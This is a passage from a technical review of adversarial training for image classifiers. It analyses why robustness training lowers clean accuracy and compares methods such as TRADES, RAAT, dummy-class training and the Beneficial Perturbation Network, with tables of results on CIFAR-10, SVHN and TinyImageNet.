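Yang and colleagues object that the artificial task is unlike real image data because its noise has no upper limit, so examples of different classes can be arbitrarily close together. They measured the gaps between classes in real data and found them wide enough for the usual budgets, including for test images. The smallest gap between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220 on CIFAR-10 and 0.110 on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. A budget of 8/255 requires a gap of only 0.063. They conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to these tasks.

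Building the perfect classifier from their proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a finite training set doesn't provide that information. The proof therefore shows that a good classifier exists, but not that any method could find it from 50,000 images.

Separation in a dataset is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample from the artificial task would pass the same test. Suppose the sample has 50,000 examples, half from each class. With a budget of 0.8, the guarantee holds only if every two examples from different classes differ by at least 1.6 in some feature. The chance that two such examples differ by less than that is 0.67 in a given weak feature and 0.67¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, in all 100. Across all 625 million pairs, the chance that even one is too close is well under one in a million. The sample would look perfectly separated, even though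 the theorem would limit every classifier's accuracy on new examples.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the underlying distributions. They argue that close pairs must be rare because none turned up in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should be possible on those images. Given the calculation above, this is a claim about the particular test images, which a classifier has to label without having seen them.

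The other common argument that the accuracy loss is avoidable comes from human vision. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) points out that people can be regarded as robust classifiers, so a robust and accurate classifier probably exists for photographs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* had already replied that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, a network restricted to the features people use would lose that advantage. The dispute is unresolved, but it concerns the last few points of accuracy more than the size of today's drops.

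### Good on training images, worse on new ones

Yang and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the training and test images of four datasets to find where the training methods might be failing.

| Dataset | Budget | Training | Clean training images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Clean only | 100.00% | 99.20% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Adversarial | 99.98% | 99.31% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | Clean only | 100.00% | 95.85% |
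| SVHN | 0.031 | Adversarial | 96.79% | 91.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Clean only | 100.00% | 93.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | Clean only | 97.72% | 93.47% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | Adversarial | 96.22% | 90.33% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points on test images but only 0.16 points on training images, so almost all of the loss was a failure to generalise. On SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the network also misclassified more of its clean training images. On MNIST, with a third of the perturbation budget that Mądry and colleagues used, clean accuracy did not fall.

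Yang and colleagues suspected that the networks were not smooth enough, meaning that their outputs still changed too quickly around each image. But by their measure, adversarial training had made the CIFAR-10 network about 16 times smoother than the ordinary one. Making networks even smoother sometimes lowered test accuracy.

They then tried dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation. It raised the clean test accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 91.68% to 93.05% on SVHN and from 83.51% to 85.20% on CIFAR-10. Dropout also helped the networks trained only on clean images a little, so the gap between the two kinds of network narrowed by less, from 4.2 to 3.6 points on SVHN and from 10.3 to 8.7 on CIFAR-10. Better regularisation therefore recovers some of the lost accuracy, but most of the loss remains.

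### Training images the network never learns

Sanyal and colleagues found a very different pattern when they trained ResNet-50 networks. They probably used CIFAR-10, but they don't name the dataset beside the results. Their attack had an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes instead of the largest single change. A budget of 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, would change each value by 4.6/255.

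| L2 budget in training | Clean training images | Clean test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.73 |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.46 |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.41 |

As the budget rises from 0 to 1, clean accuracy falls by 13.95 points on training images and 13.63 on test images, so the gap between training and test accuracy hardly changes. These networks failed to fit about one training image in seven, even in its clean form, but they generalised no worse than the ordinary network.

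The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. A network can memorise difficult images late in training, so the length of training may decide whether the loss appears on the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed this late memorisation in PGD training on CIFAR-10, in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, accuracy on attacked versions of the hardest training images began to climb, and accuracy on attacked test images fell rapidly from then on. A network stopped before this stage would leave unlearned many training images that it would fit with longer training. Clean test accuracy ends up low either way, at 81.62% in one study and 83.51% in the other. Differences in budget type or image treatment could also have contributed to the different results.

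Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training images that robust networks get wrong and found that some are mislabelled in the dataset. Ordinary networks memorise these wrong labels, while robust ones tend not to. In a controlled test, the researchers gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, or 9,000. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set, and an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 images, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted about 8,000 of the random labels.

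Ignoring wrong labels shouldn't harm accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The loss comes from unusual images with correct labels, such as a rare kind of cat. When the training set has only one such cat, it is hard to distinguish from a mislabelled dog, and a robust network learns neither. An ordinary network memorises the cat and then recognises a similar one in the test set.

Sanyal and colleagues support this with pairs of nearly identical training and test images. The ordinary network classified both images in each pair correctly, while the robust network misclassified both. They found these pairs by hand among the training images with the most influence on each test image, so the pairs illustrate the mechanism but don't show how many test errors it causes. Broader evidence comes from self-influence, which measures how much a network's success on an image depends on having trained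 on that image. Self-influence was higher than average among the images that only the robust network misclassified.

A two-dimensional experiment shows the trade-off. The data filled separate circles of different sizes, each belonging to one of two classes. Ordinary networks classified every circle correctly but drew boundaries very close to many of them. Adversarially trained networks kept a wide margin around the large circles but misclassified the small ones.

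### Why hard images teach so little under attack

Lee and colleagues measured how much a network can learn from difficult images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest.

| Training images | Clean-only training: clean accuracy | PGD training: clean accuracy | PGD training: adversarial accuracy |
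|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The two sets were almost equally useful for clean-only training. PGD training lost 17 points of clean accuracy on the easy set and 58 on the hard one, where its adversarial accuracy was worse than guessing.

To explain this, they add strong and weak features to the artificial task. They assume that hard images have no strong feature, only weak ones that an attacker can reverse and some detail specific to each image that the network can memorise. A network trained only on clean images can use the weak features, which also occur in other images. Adversarial training makes the network discard them, so it can only memorise the detail.

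They also show why a perturbation makes a hard image even harder. For example, a linear classifier that uses the logistic function to turn scores into probabilities might give an easy image a score of 4 and a hard image a score of 1. The attack lowers each score by 1.

| Image | Probability of a wrong answer, clean | Probability of a wrong answer, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hard | 0.27 | 0.50 |

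The attack adds 0.03 to the error on the easy image and 0.23 to the error on the hard one. Since this error scales the gradient that updates the weights, hard images contribute a larger share of each update in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

Lee and colleagues tested whether clean accuracy improves without the hard images. They removed 10,000 images from the full training set and trained on the other 40,000 with PGD.

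| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised adversarial accuracy by 1.6 points, about twice the standard error for a test set of 10,000 images. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, so memorising those images helps with clean test images. Adversarial training therefore reduces clean accuracy because it gains much less from the hard images than clean-only training does, not because having them in the training set is harmful.

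Another of their experiments shows that training carries over very little to unfamiliar hard images. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images could reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of them, while one trained on the other 45,000 images scored 0% on the same attacked images. Part of that gap comes from the selection, since the researchers chose images that networks tend to get wrong, but easy images showed no comparable gap.

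Lee and colleagues designed their remedy to improve robustness. It softens each training label in proportion to the image's difficulty, so the network is trained toward less than full confidence. When they applied ordinary label smoothing to only the hard images, adversarial accuracy rose but clean accuracy fell slightly, so this approach doesn't recover the lost clean accuracy.

### Margins wider than the budget

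Adversarial training can also push the decision boundary further from an image than robustness requires. An image's margin in a given direction is its distance to the boundary in that direction. With a budget of 8/255, a margin just above 8/255 is enough. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and that this lowers accuracy.

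The likely reason is that some regions contain training images from only one class. When both classes are present, the perturbed images of each keep the boundary away from that class. Without training images from the other class, the boundary can move outwards until it takes in places where new images of that other class will appear. The network then misclassifies those images even when they are clean, and these errors don't show up on the training set.

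Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli restrain the margin with extra training points, which they call helper examples. As *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, summarises the method, each helper example lies twice as far from the clean image as the adversarial example does:

$$\tilde{x} = x + 2\delta, \qquad \tilde{y} = \arg\max f_{std}(x + \delta)$$

Here δ is the adversarial perturbation and f_std is a network trained only on clean images. The helper's label is the class f_std assigns to the ordinary adversarial example, which is often the wrong class. With a budget of 8/255, the robust network must keep the correct answer up to 8/255 from the image, while training on the helper encourages it to give a different answer at 16/255.

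Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable improvement in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. If that holds, robustness at the chosen budget did not require losing the accuracy they recovered. However, the helper labels come from a network trained on clean images, so some of the improvement may come from what that network learned rather than from the narrower margin. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), from a second group, similarly describes excessive margins as a partial cause of the trade-off.

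In a 2026 experiment, Wang and colleagues traced another avoidable part of the loss in clean accuracy to images that are already close to the decision boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and identified "boundary samples", the training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified after an attack of only 0.8/255. They then reduced the perturbations on these images to 0.8/255 or to zero and left the others at full strength.

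Weakening the perturbations on the boundary samples barely changed robustness, but a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images instead sharply reduced robustness.

Wang and colleagues think these heavily perturbed images contain no pattern that generalizes to new images. In their view, the network fits them by creating small, fragmented regions that complicate the boundary, and clean test images can fall into a region of the wrong class. The experiment is more direct evidence of the loss of clean accuracy than of this cause, because the researchers infer the boundary's shape from the accuracy figures. Their training method gives boundary samples a reduced, fixed perturbation and adds a term that makes the network's output change more evenly between perturbed copies of an image. They report better clean accuracy and robustness than four standard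 methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

Some earlier methods gave such images extra weight because they are the most vulnerable, while others, including the helper method, reduced their weight or perturbation. The 2026 result suggests that the second approach is better for clean accuracy. But the baseline in that experiment included some clean images, because Wang and colleagues left every image that the network misclassified unperturbed. The boundary samples might behave differently in a network trained only on adversarial examples.

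## Putting clean images back into training

The most direct way to recover clean accuracy is to train on clean images again. With a one-step attack, making half of each batch clean restores most of the lost accuracy and barely lowers adversarial accuracy. With PGD, the gain in clean accuracy usually comes with lower robustness, and several newer methods change the loss function or the labels to avoid this.

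### How many clean images a batch needs

Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of adversarial examples in each batch of 32 images while training Inception v3 on ImageNet. They made each example by taking one step towards the least likely class and tested the networks with the same attack.

| Adversarial images | Clean images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, 8/255 | Adversarial accuracy, 16/255 |
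|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 78.2% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 28 | 78.3% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 24 | 78.1% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 16 | 77.6% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 8 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 0 | 76.3% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Replacing the first 16 clean images raised adversarial accuracy at 16/255 by 45.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Replacing the other 16 raised adversarial accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Replacing the last eight of these lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points, about three standard errors, and didn't improve adversarial accuracy.

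Each of the last eight clean images was worth 0.10 points of clean accuracy on average, compared with 0.04 for each of the first 16 removed. The loss function may explain this difference. It gives adversarial examples their own weight, λ:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(\theta, x_{adv}, y)\Big)$$

Here m is the batch size and k is the number of adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues normally set λ to 0.3, so the adversarial half of a batch had only 23% of the total weight. They don't say whether they kept this setting when they varied k. If they did, the last eight clean images still had 53% of the weight, and removing them cut the clean share to zero in one step. Clean accuracy would then have fallen less per percentage point of clean weight removed at the end than at the start.

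The perturbations in the batches of 32 adversarial examples were also often small. Kurakin and colleagues recommend random budgets from 0 to 16/255, with small values the most common. About 10% are below 1/255, which leaves the image almost clean, and 40% are below 4/255. They also trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates, so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. If both practices applied here, even the network in the last row had trained on some clean images.

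That may help explain why it lost only 1.9 points of clean accuracy. In Xie and Yuille's experiments, also on ImageNet, adversarial-only training with PGD at a fixed budget of 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 points.

### Half-clean batches under PGD

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on examples from iterative attacks, but the networks didn't become robust, and accuracy on clean images still fell significantly. They suggest that much larger networks may be necessary.

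Xie and Yuille later trained robust networks with PGD. When they added a clean copy of every image, the networks regained nearly all their clean accuracy but lost nearly half their robustness. In the earlier one-step experiment, adding clean images barely reduced robustness.

Including clean images does not always remove the drop in clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reports that clean accuracy declines as the training attack gets stronger, even when the batches also contain clean images.

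*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) includes a theoretical example in which half-clean training ends with exactly the same error as adversarial-only training. To see how this can happen, suppose a dataset contains 70 identical pictures of a cat and 30 identical pictures of a dog, and the perturbation budget lets an attacker turn either picture into the other. Clean-only training can classify all 100 correctly, but adversarial-only training does best by answering "cat" for both pictures, which gives an error rate of 30%.

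Half the training images are now clean. If the network distinguishes between the two pictures, the attacker turns every cat in the other half into the dog picture and every dog into the cat picture.

| Picture the network receives | From clean images | From attacked images | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat picture | 70 labelled "cat" | 30 labelled "dog" | "Cat" |
| Dog picture | 30 labelled "dog" | 70 labelled "cat" | "Cat" |

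The attacked cats outnumber the clean dogs, so the network still labels both "cat" and its error rate stays at 30%. If clean images have 80% of the weight, the dog picture counts as a dog 24 times (0.8 × 30) and as a cat 14 times (0.2 × 70), and the network classifies every clean image correctly. The label switches from "cat" to "dog" when the clean share passes 70%.

The artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones has a similar threshold. If p is 0.95, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has an adversarial error rate of at least 1 − 19δ. Suppose training minimises a weighted average of the two error rates, with a share α for clean examples. For δ between 0 and 0.05, the average is at least

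$$\alpha\delta + (1-\alpha)(1-19\delta)$$

When α is below 0.95, this expression falls as δ rises, so the best classifier still uses only the strong feature and has 95% clean accuracy, the same as with no clean examples in training. Above 0.95, the weak features become the better choice.

Real networks respond more gradually, as both ImageNet experiments show. Classes in real datasets are also usually too far apart for a budget of 8/255 to turn an image of one class into an image of another. But with the much larger budget of 0.3 on colour photographs, the right answer for a clean image could conflict with the right answer for an attacked one.

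### Tying the clean and attacked predictions together

Mixed training compares the network's predictions on clean and attacked images separately with the true label. Another approach compares only the clean prediction with the label, and trains the network to make the same prediction on the attacked image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a widely used method of this kind.

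Robust error, the share of images that the network misclassifies under attack, is the sum of two parts. Natural error is the share that it misclassifies when clean. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies after an attack, because the decision boundary is too close.

The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \cdot KL\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_{adv})\big), \qquad KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

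Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives an image. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The attack also has to change. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it as a few PGD steps that increase the KL divergence. These steps don't use the true label, which removes the most obvious source of label leaking.

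When λ is zero, TRADES trains only on clean images. When λ is very large, the second term dominates, and the network can reduce it to zero by giving every image the same probabilities. A two-class example shows what happens in between. A confident network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image, and a less confident one gives it 0.7. An attack lowers both to 0.6.

| Network | Clean loss | KL divergence | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 6 |
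|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Cautious | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The confident network has the lower total loss at λ = 1 and the cautious one at λ = 6, with the switch at about λ = 1.2. PGD-only training would give both networks the same loss, since that loss depends only on the probability under attack, which is 0.6 for both. TRADES with a large λ can therefore favour less certain clean predictions, even though it includes a clean loss term and PGD-only training does not.

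In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared TRADES with PGD-only training. They set λ to 6, within the 6 to 8 range that gave the best robustness in their tests. Both methods used a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the figures are averages of three runs. CIFAR-100 has the same image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Dataset and network | Clean, PGD only | Clean, TRADES | AutoAttack, PGD only | AutoAttack, TRADES |
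|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 79.67% | 46.74% | 47.62% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% | 85.35% | 50.96% | 51.88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% | 55.39% | 25.02% | 24.51% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% | 46.75% | 17.07% | 16.60% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% | 51.14% | 20.00% | 20.02% |

Compared with PGD-only training, TRADES lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raised robustness by about a point. For the ResNet-18, natural error rose from 17.1% to 20.3%, while boundary error fell from 36.2% to 32.1%, assuming AutoAttack is close to the worst case. On TinyImageNet, the wider network gained 3.4 points of clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. TRADES makes the balance between clean accuracy and robustness adjustable, but adding a clean loss term does not guarantee higher clean accuracy than PGD-only training.

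### Changing the perturbation or the label

Some methods treat the clean and attacked versions of an image differently. An early example is *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020), which trained a network on clean and one-step adversarial images together but softened the labels of the adversarial ones. If a step of 0.04 pushes an image of a cat towards "dog", its label becomes 96% cat and 4% dog. This fits the earlier finding that a perturbation contains real features of the class it points towards.

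Laugros and colleagues report greater robustness to five attacks, including ten-step PGD, with no loss of clean accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their method also uses Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Mixup normally improves clean accuracy by itself, so it may account for part of the result.

Wang and colleagues based their 2026 method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), on their experiments with boundary samples. If an attack with a tenth of the normal perturbation budget already fools the network on an image, RAAT uses that smaller budget for the image. It uses the full budget for the rest. This puts nearly clean images back into training, but only where the network has trouble.

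RAAT adds a second loss term. For each image, RAAT makes two versions by cropping and mirroring, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions pixel by pixel. The term trains the network to match its prediction for this blend to the same blend of its predictions for the two clean versions. With a blend of 30% and 70%, for example, clean predictions of 0.9 and 0.7 for "cat" give a target of 0.76. The term applies only to images that the network classifies correctly when clean.

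| Dataset (ResNet-18) | Clean, PGD only | Clean, RAAT | AutoAttack, PGD only | AutoAttack, RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 58.53% | 25.02% | 25.65% |
| TinyImageNet | 46.32% | 46.77% | 17.07% | 17.88% |

RAAT improves accuracy on both clean and attacked images on all three datasets, but the gains on clean images are small. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so RAAT's gain of 0.77 points recovers less than a tenth of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. An older method, Cons-AT, seems to provide much of the same gain by training the network to make its predictions agree for two attacked versions of the same image. It reached 83.42% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 47.72% against AutoAttack, and its differences from RAAT are about the size of the variation between runs.

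The gain in clean accuracy disappears against a stronger baseline. Weight averaging, which combines a network's parameters from different points in training, can improve PGD-only training without changing the loss or labels. Wang and colleagues compared weight-averaged PGD-only training with a version of RAAT built on a method that already includes averaging, and with RPAT, a 2025 method that encourages the network's response to change smoothly as the perturbation grows. All three methods used PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10.

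| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| RPAT | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| RAAT with weight averaging | 82.76% | 51.65% |

RAAT is 1.8 points more robust than PGD with weight averaging but 0.7 points less accurate on clean images. RPAT also gains robustness and loses clean accuracy. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100. Some of these figures come from other papers, so small gaps may reflect differences in training settings. Still, the results suggest that the newer methods improve the balance mainly by making networks more robust, and recover little clean accuracy.

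### Giving attacked images a class of their own

In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported much larger gains in clean accuracy with dummy classes-based adversarial training (DUCAT). They had found that up to 40% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images in their experiments defeated every common form of adversarial training. They concluded that requiring a network to put the clean and attacked versions of an image in the same class may be too strict.

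DUCAT doubles the number of classes by giving each one a dummy partner, such as "dummy cat" for "cat". A clean image of a cat is labeled mostly "cat" and partly "dummy cat", perhaps 75% and 25%, and an attacked image gets the reverse. The loss is a weighted sum over clean and attacked images. At test time, a simple rule outside the network changes any "dummy cat" prediction to "cat".

The labels for clean and attacked images have to overlap. When Wang and colleagues labelled clean cat images purely as "cat" and attacked ones purely as "dummy cat", accuracy was very high on clean images and against ten-step PGD but collapsed against AutoAttack, because the network had learned to recognise the training attack.

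With the overlapping labels, DUCAT appeared to raise both clean accuracy and accuracy against AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy against AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 46.32% to 56.18% and accuracy against AutoAttack from 17.07% to 18.68%. Part of the clean gain may come from training on clean images, which the PGD-only baseline doesn't do. A network trained on the same mixture of clean and adversarial images with ordinary labels would be a better control. DUCAT helped less when combined with TRADES, where clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.9 points.

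The gain in robustness disappeared under an attack designed for dummy classes. A standard attack changes the image to make any other class score higher than "cat", and "dummy cat" is often the easiest class to raise. Suppose the network scores an image at 4 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". If the attack changes these scores to 2, 5 and 1, "dummy cat" scores highest, but the final answer is still "cat" because "dummy cat" counts as "cat". To cause an error, the attack has to raise some other class above both.

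In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an attack that lowers both scores at once, concentrating at each step on the higher one. They ran it on the networks from the DUCAT paper, with the same budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD only | 82.92% | 46.74% | Not applicable |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with dummy classes | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
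| CIFAR-100 | PGD only | 56.56% | 25.02% | Not applicable |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD with dummy classes | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |

The CIFAR-10 network with dummy classes is therefore about 17 points less robust than the one without them, instead of 12 points more robust. The full attack takes 1,000 steps, but a 100-step version reduced accuracy to 32.01%. More steps of an ordinary attack would not have revealed the weakness, since AutoAttack used 4,900 and did not reveal it.

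DUCAT did raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.9 points, but doing so reduced robustness, as it did when Xie and Yuille added clean images. Yu and colleagues did not test the TinyImageNet network, so its reported robustness remains doubtful.

### Full recovery after mixed FGSM training

Mixed FGSM training restored all the lost clean accuracy in the three-dataset experiment by Wen and colleagues, and the networks also did well against FGSM. Neither result shows that the networks were robust. The mixed loss is the sum of a clean term and an FGSM term, and a network can reduce both by classifying clean images by their content and FGSM examples by recognising the attack.

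The two can easily coexist, as the extra input z from the section on label leaking shows. Its contribution to the score was −z + 20z³, which is zero on clean images. Suppose a network adds 100 times this amount to the score of an ordinary, fragile classifier. A positive score means class A, which is the correct class for the image below. The ordinary classifier gives this image a score of 5 when it is clean and −10 after either attack.

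| Image | Ordinary score | Contribution of z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 0 | 5 (right) |
| FGSM, z = 0.3 | −10 | +24 | 14 (right) |
| PGD, z = 0.13 | −10 | −8.6 | −18.6 (wrong) |

The new network has exactly the same clean accuracy as the ordinary one and resists FGSM, but it does worse than the ordinary one against PGD. Adding more clean images to the training set would not expose the problem, because z never affects them.

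One-step training can also fail against stronger attacks even without label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with single steps towards the least likely class. It lost only 0.9 points of clean accuracy and scored about 74% against the same one-step attack at 16/255. When the attack took many small steps towards that class, the network scored 1.5%, close to an ordinary network's 0.7%.

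Results with stronger attacks are also a reason to be suspicious of a full recovery in clean accuracy. A network that PGD training makes robust on a difficult dataset usually loses some clean accuracy, and restoring it usually lowers robustness. The mixed-trained TinyImageNet network would be a remarkable exception if it were robust with no loss of clean accuracy.

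## Perturbing the biases: the Beneficial Perturbation Network

Wen and colleagues also tried to recover clean accuracy without giving the network any clean images. Their Beneficial Perturbation Network (BPN) has the same architecture as the ordinary network but updates some of its biases by a different rule. When both were trained only on adversarial examples, BPN was more accurate on clean images than the ordinary network on all three datasets, but on TinyImageNet it recovered only 2 of the 46 points lost.

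A bias is a number that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. BPN changes the biases of the last few fully connected layers, which do the classifying, and leaves the convolutional layers alone. Each changed layer computes

$$V^{i+1} = W^i V^i + b_{BP}^i$$

Here Vⁱ holds the activations entering layer i, Wⁱ the weights, and b_BP the "beneficial perturbation bias", with one value per unit. An ordinary layer with normal biases performs the same calculation. A trained BPN is therefore an ordinary network, and any advantage must come from the values that training gives its weights and biases.

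The rule adds little computation because it reuses gradients that training computes anyway. Wen and colleagues count 3,096 extra operations in the backward pass of a ResNet-50, an increase of 0.006%. They intended BPN mainly to make networks robust with little extra computation while training on only clean images, and treated adversarial-only training as a second use.

### Cancelling the attack inside the network

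An attack on an image also shifts the activations in later layers. Wen and colleagues propose that the biases shift them back:

$$x^*_{cln} \approx x^*_{cln} + \delta^*_{AP} + \delta_{BP}$$

The asterisks mark activations rather than pixels. δ*_AP is the shift that the attack causes, and δ_BP is the perturbation stored in the biases. In adversarial-only training, this cancellation would turn some adversarial examples back into clean ones inside the network. Wen and colleagues attribute the network's higher clean accuracy to the resulting diversity of clean examples, which they say helps it generalise.

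The idea came from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. Wen and Itti (2019), in *Beneficial perturbation network for continual learning*, gave a network extra units for each task and switched on the units for the current task at test time. Wen, Rios and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial Perturbation Network for designing general adaptive artificial intelligence systems*, stored the perturbations in biases instead, which added only 0.3% to the parameter count per task. Training on a new task shifts the activations for an old one, and the old task's biases are meant to shift them back.

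A bias suits that job because it applies the same correction to every image in a task. Defending against attacks is harder because each image gets its own adversarial perturbation. The defence also uses one set of biases for both clean and attacked images.

### Which way the biases move

The update has three steps. The first computes an adversarial direction from the true label, the second reverses its sign, and the third applies gradient descent:

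$$d_{AP} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_b L), \qquad db = -d_{AP}, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta \, db$$

Here η is the learning rate, and ε sets the size of the step rather than a limit on pixel changes. Substituting the first two steps into the third gives

$$b \leftarrow b + \eta\varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_b L)$$

The minus signs in the second and third steps cancel out, so this rule follows the gradient. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises, so the rule raises the loss.

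One logistic unit is enough to check this. Suppose a positive score means class A and the image belongs to class A. If the weighted inputs sum to 0.5 and the bias is 0.5, the score is 1 and the loss is 0.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to the bias is −0.269, which is negative because a larger bias would make the correct answer more likely. The table shows one step of each rule with η at 0.1 and ε at 1.

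| Rule | Change in bias | New score | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| Opposite sign | +0.1 | 1.1 | 0.287 |
| Ordinary gradient descent | +0.027 | 1.027 | 0.306 |

The paper's text describes the second row. Wen and colleagues write that the biases move away from the adversarial direction and help the network classify correctly. They state the training objective as minimising the loss over both weights and biases.

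An earlier version of the study has the opposite conflict between its prose and its printed rule. In *Adversarial Training*, Wen and Itti (2019) write that the biases store adversarial perturbations and that the rest of the network learns to withstand them, which describes a rule that raises the loss. But for a version of the bias built as a product of two factors, they print ε times the sign of the gradient as the "gradient" of the first factor. An optimiser would normally subtract this term, which would lower the loss.

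The two papers also report the same accuracies, to the second decimal place, on MNIST and FashionMNIST after adversarial-only and mixed training, except for two figures for the modified network on MNIST. Wen and Itti probably ran one set of experiments and described it in two opposite ways.

If the update rule actually used lowers the loss, BPN is an ordinary network with fixed-size bias updates. Ordinary updates shrink with the gradient, but these don't, so the biases would never quite settle. Any advantage would have to come from the larger updates or from the biases' continued movement.

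If the real rule raises the loss, the bias updates oppose the weight updates, which lower it. This resembles adversarial training with the perturbation inside the network, except that a whole batch shares one perturbation and nothing limits its size. Suppose a unit's weights give a class A image a score of 2 and a class B image a score of −2, and the bias has drifted to 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the bias, taken over the two images, is slightly positive. Gradient descent would move the bias back towards zero, but the printed rule raises it by another 0.1. After twenty of these steps the bias is 2.1 and the unit misclassifies the class B image. In a real network the weights would change too and might compensate, so training could still succeed.

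The continual-learning experiments give a weak hint about the direction of the update. In both papers, the same network failed when the researchers trained the extra units with ordinary gradient descent. This contrast would be easier to explain if the sign rule moved in the opposite direction from gradient descent, but the difference in step size might also explain it. Without the code, the question remains unresolved.

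### Results after adversarial-only training

| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary network | 95.54% | 65.64% | 18.67% |
| Clean accuracy, BPN | 97.32% | 71.54% | 20.69% |
| Gain in points | 1.78 | 5.90 | 2.02 |
| Original drop in points | 3.47 | 23.53 | 45.63 |
| Share of the drop recovered | 51% | 25% | 4% |
| Adversarial accuracy, ordinary network | 99.01% | 91.49% | 68.52% |
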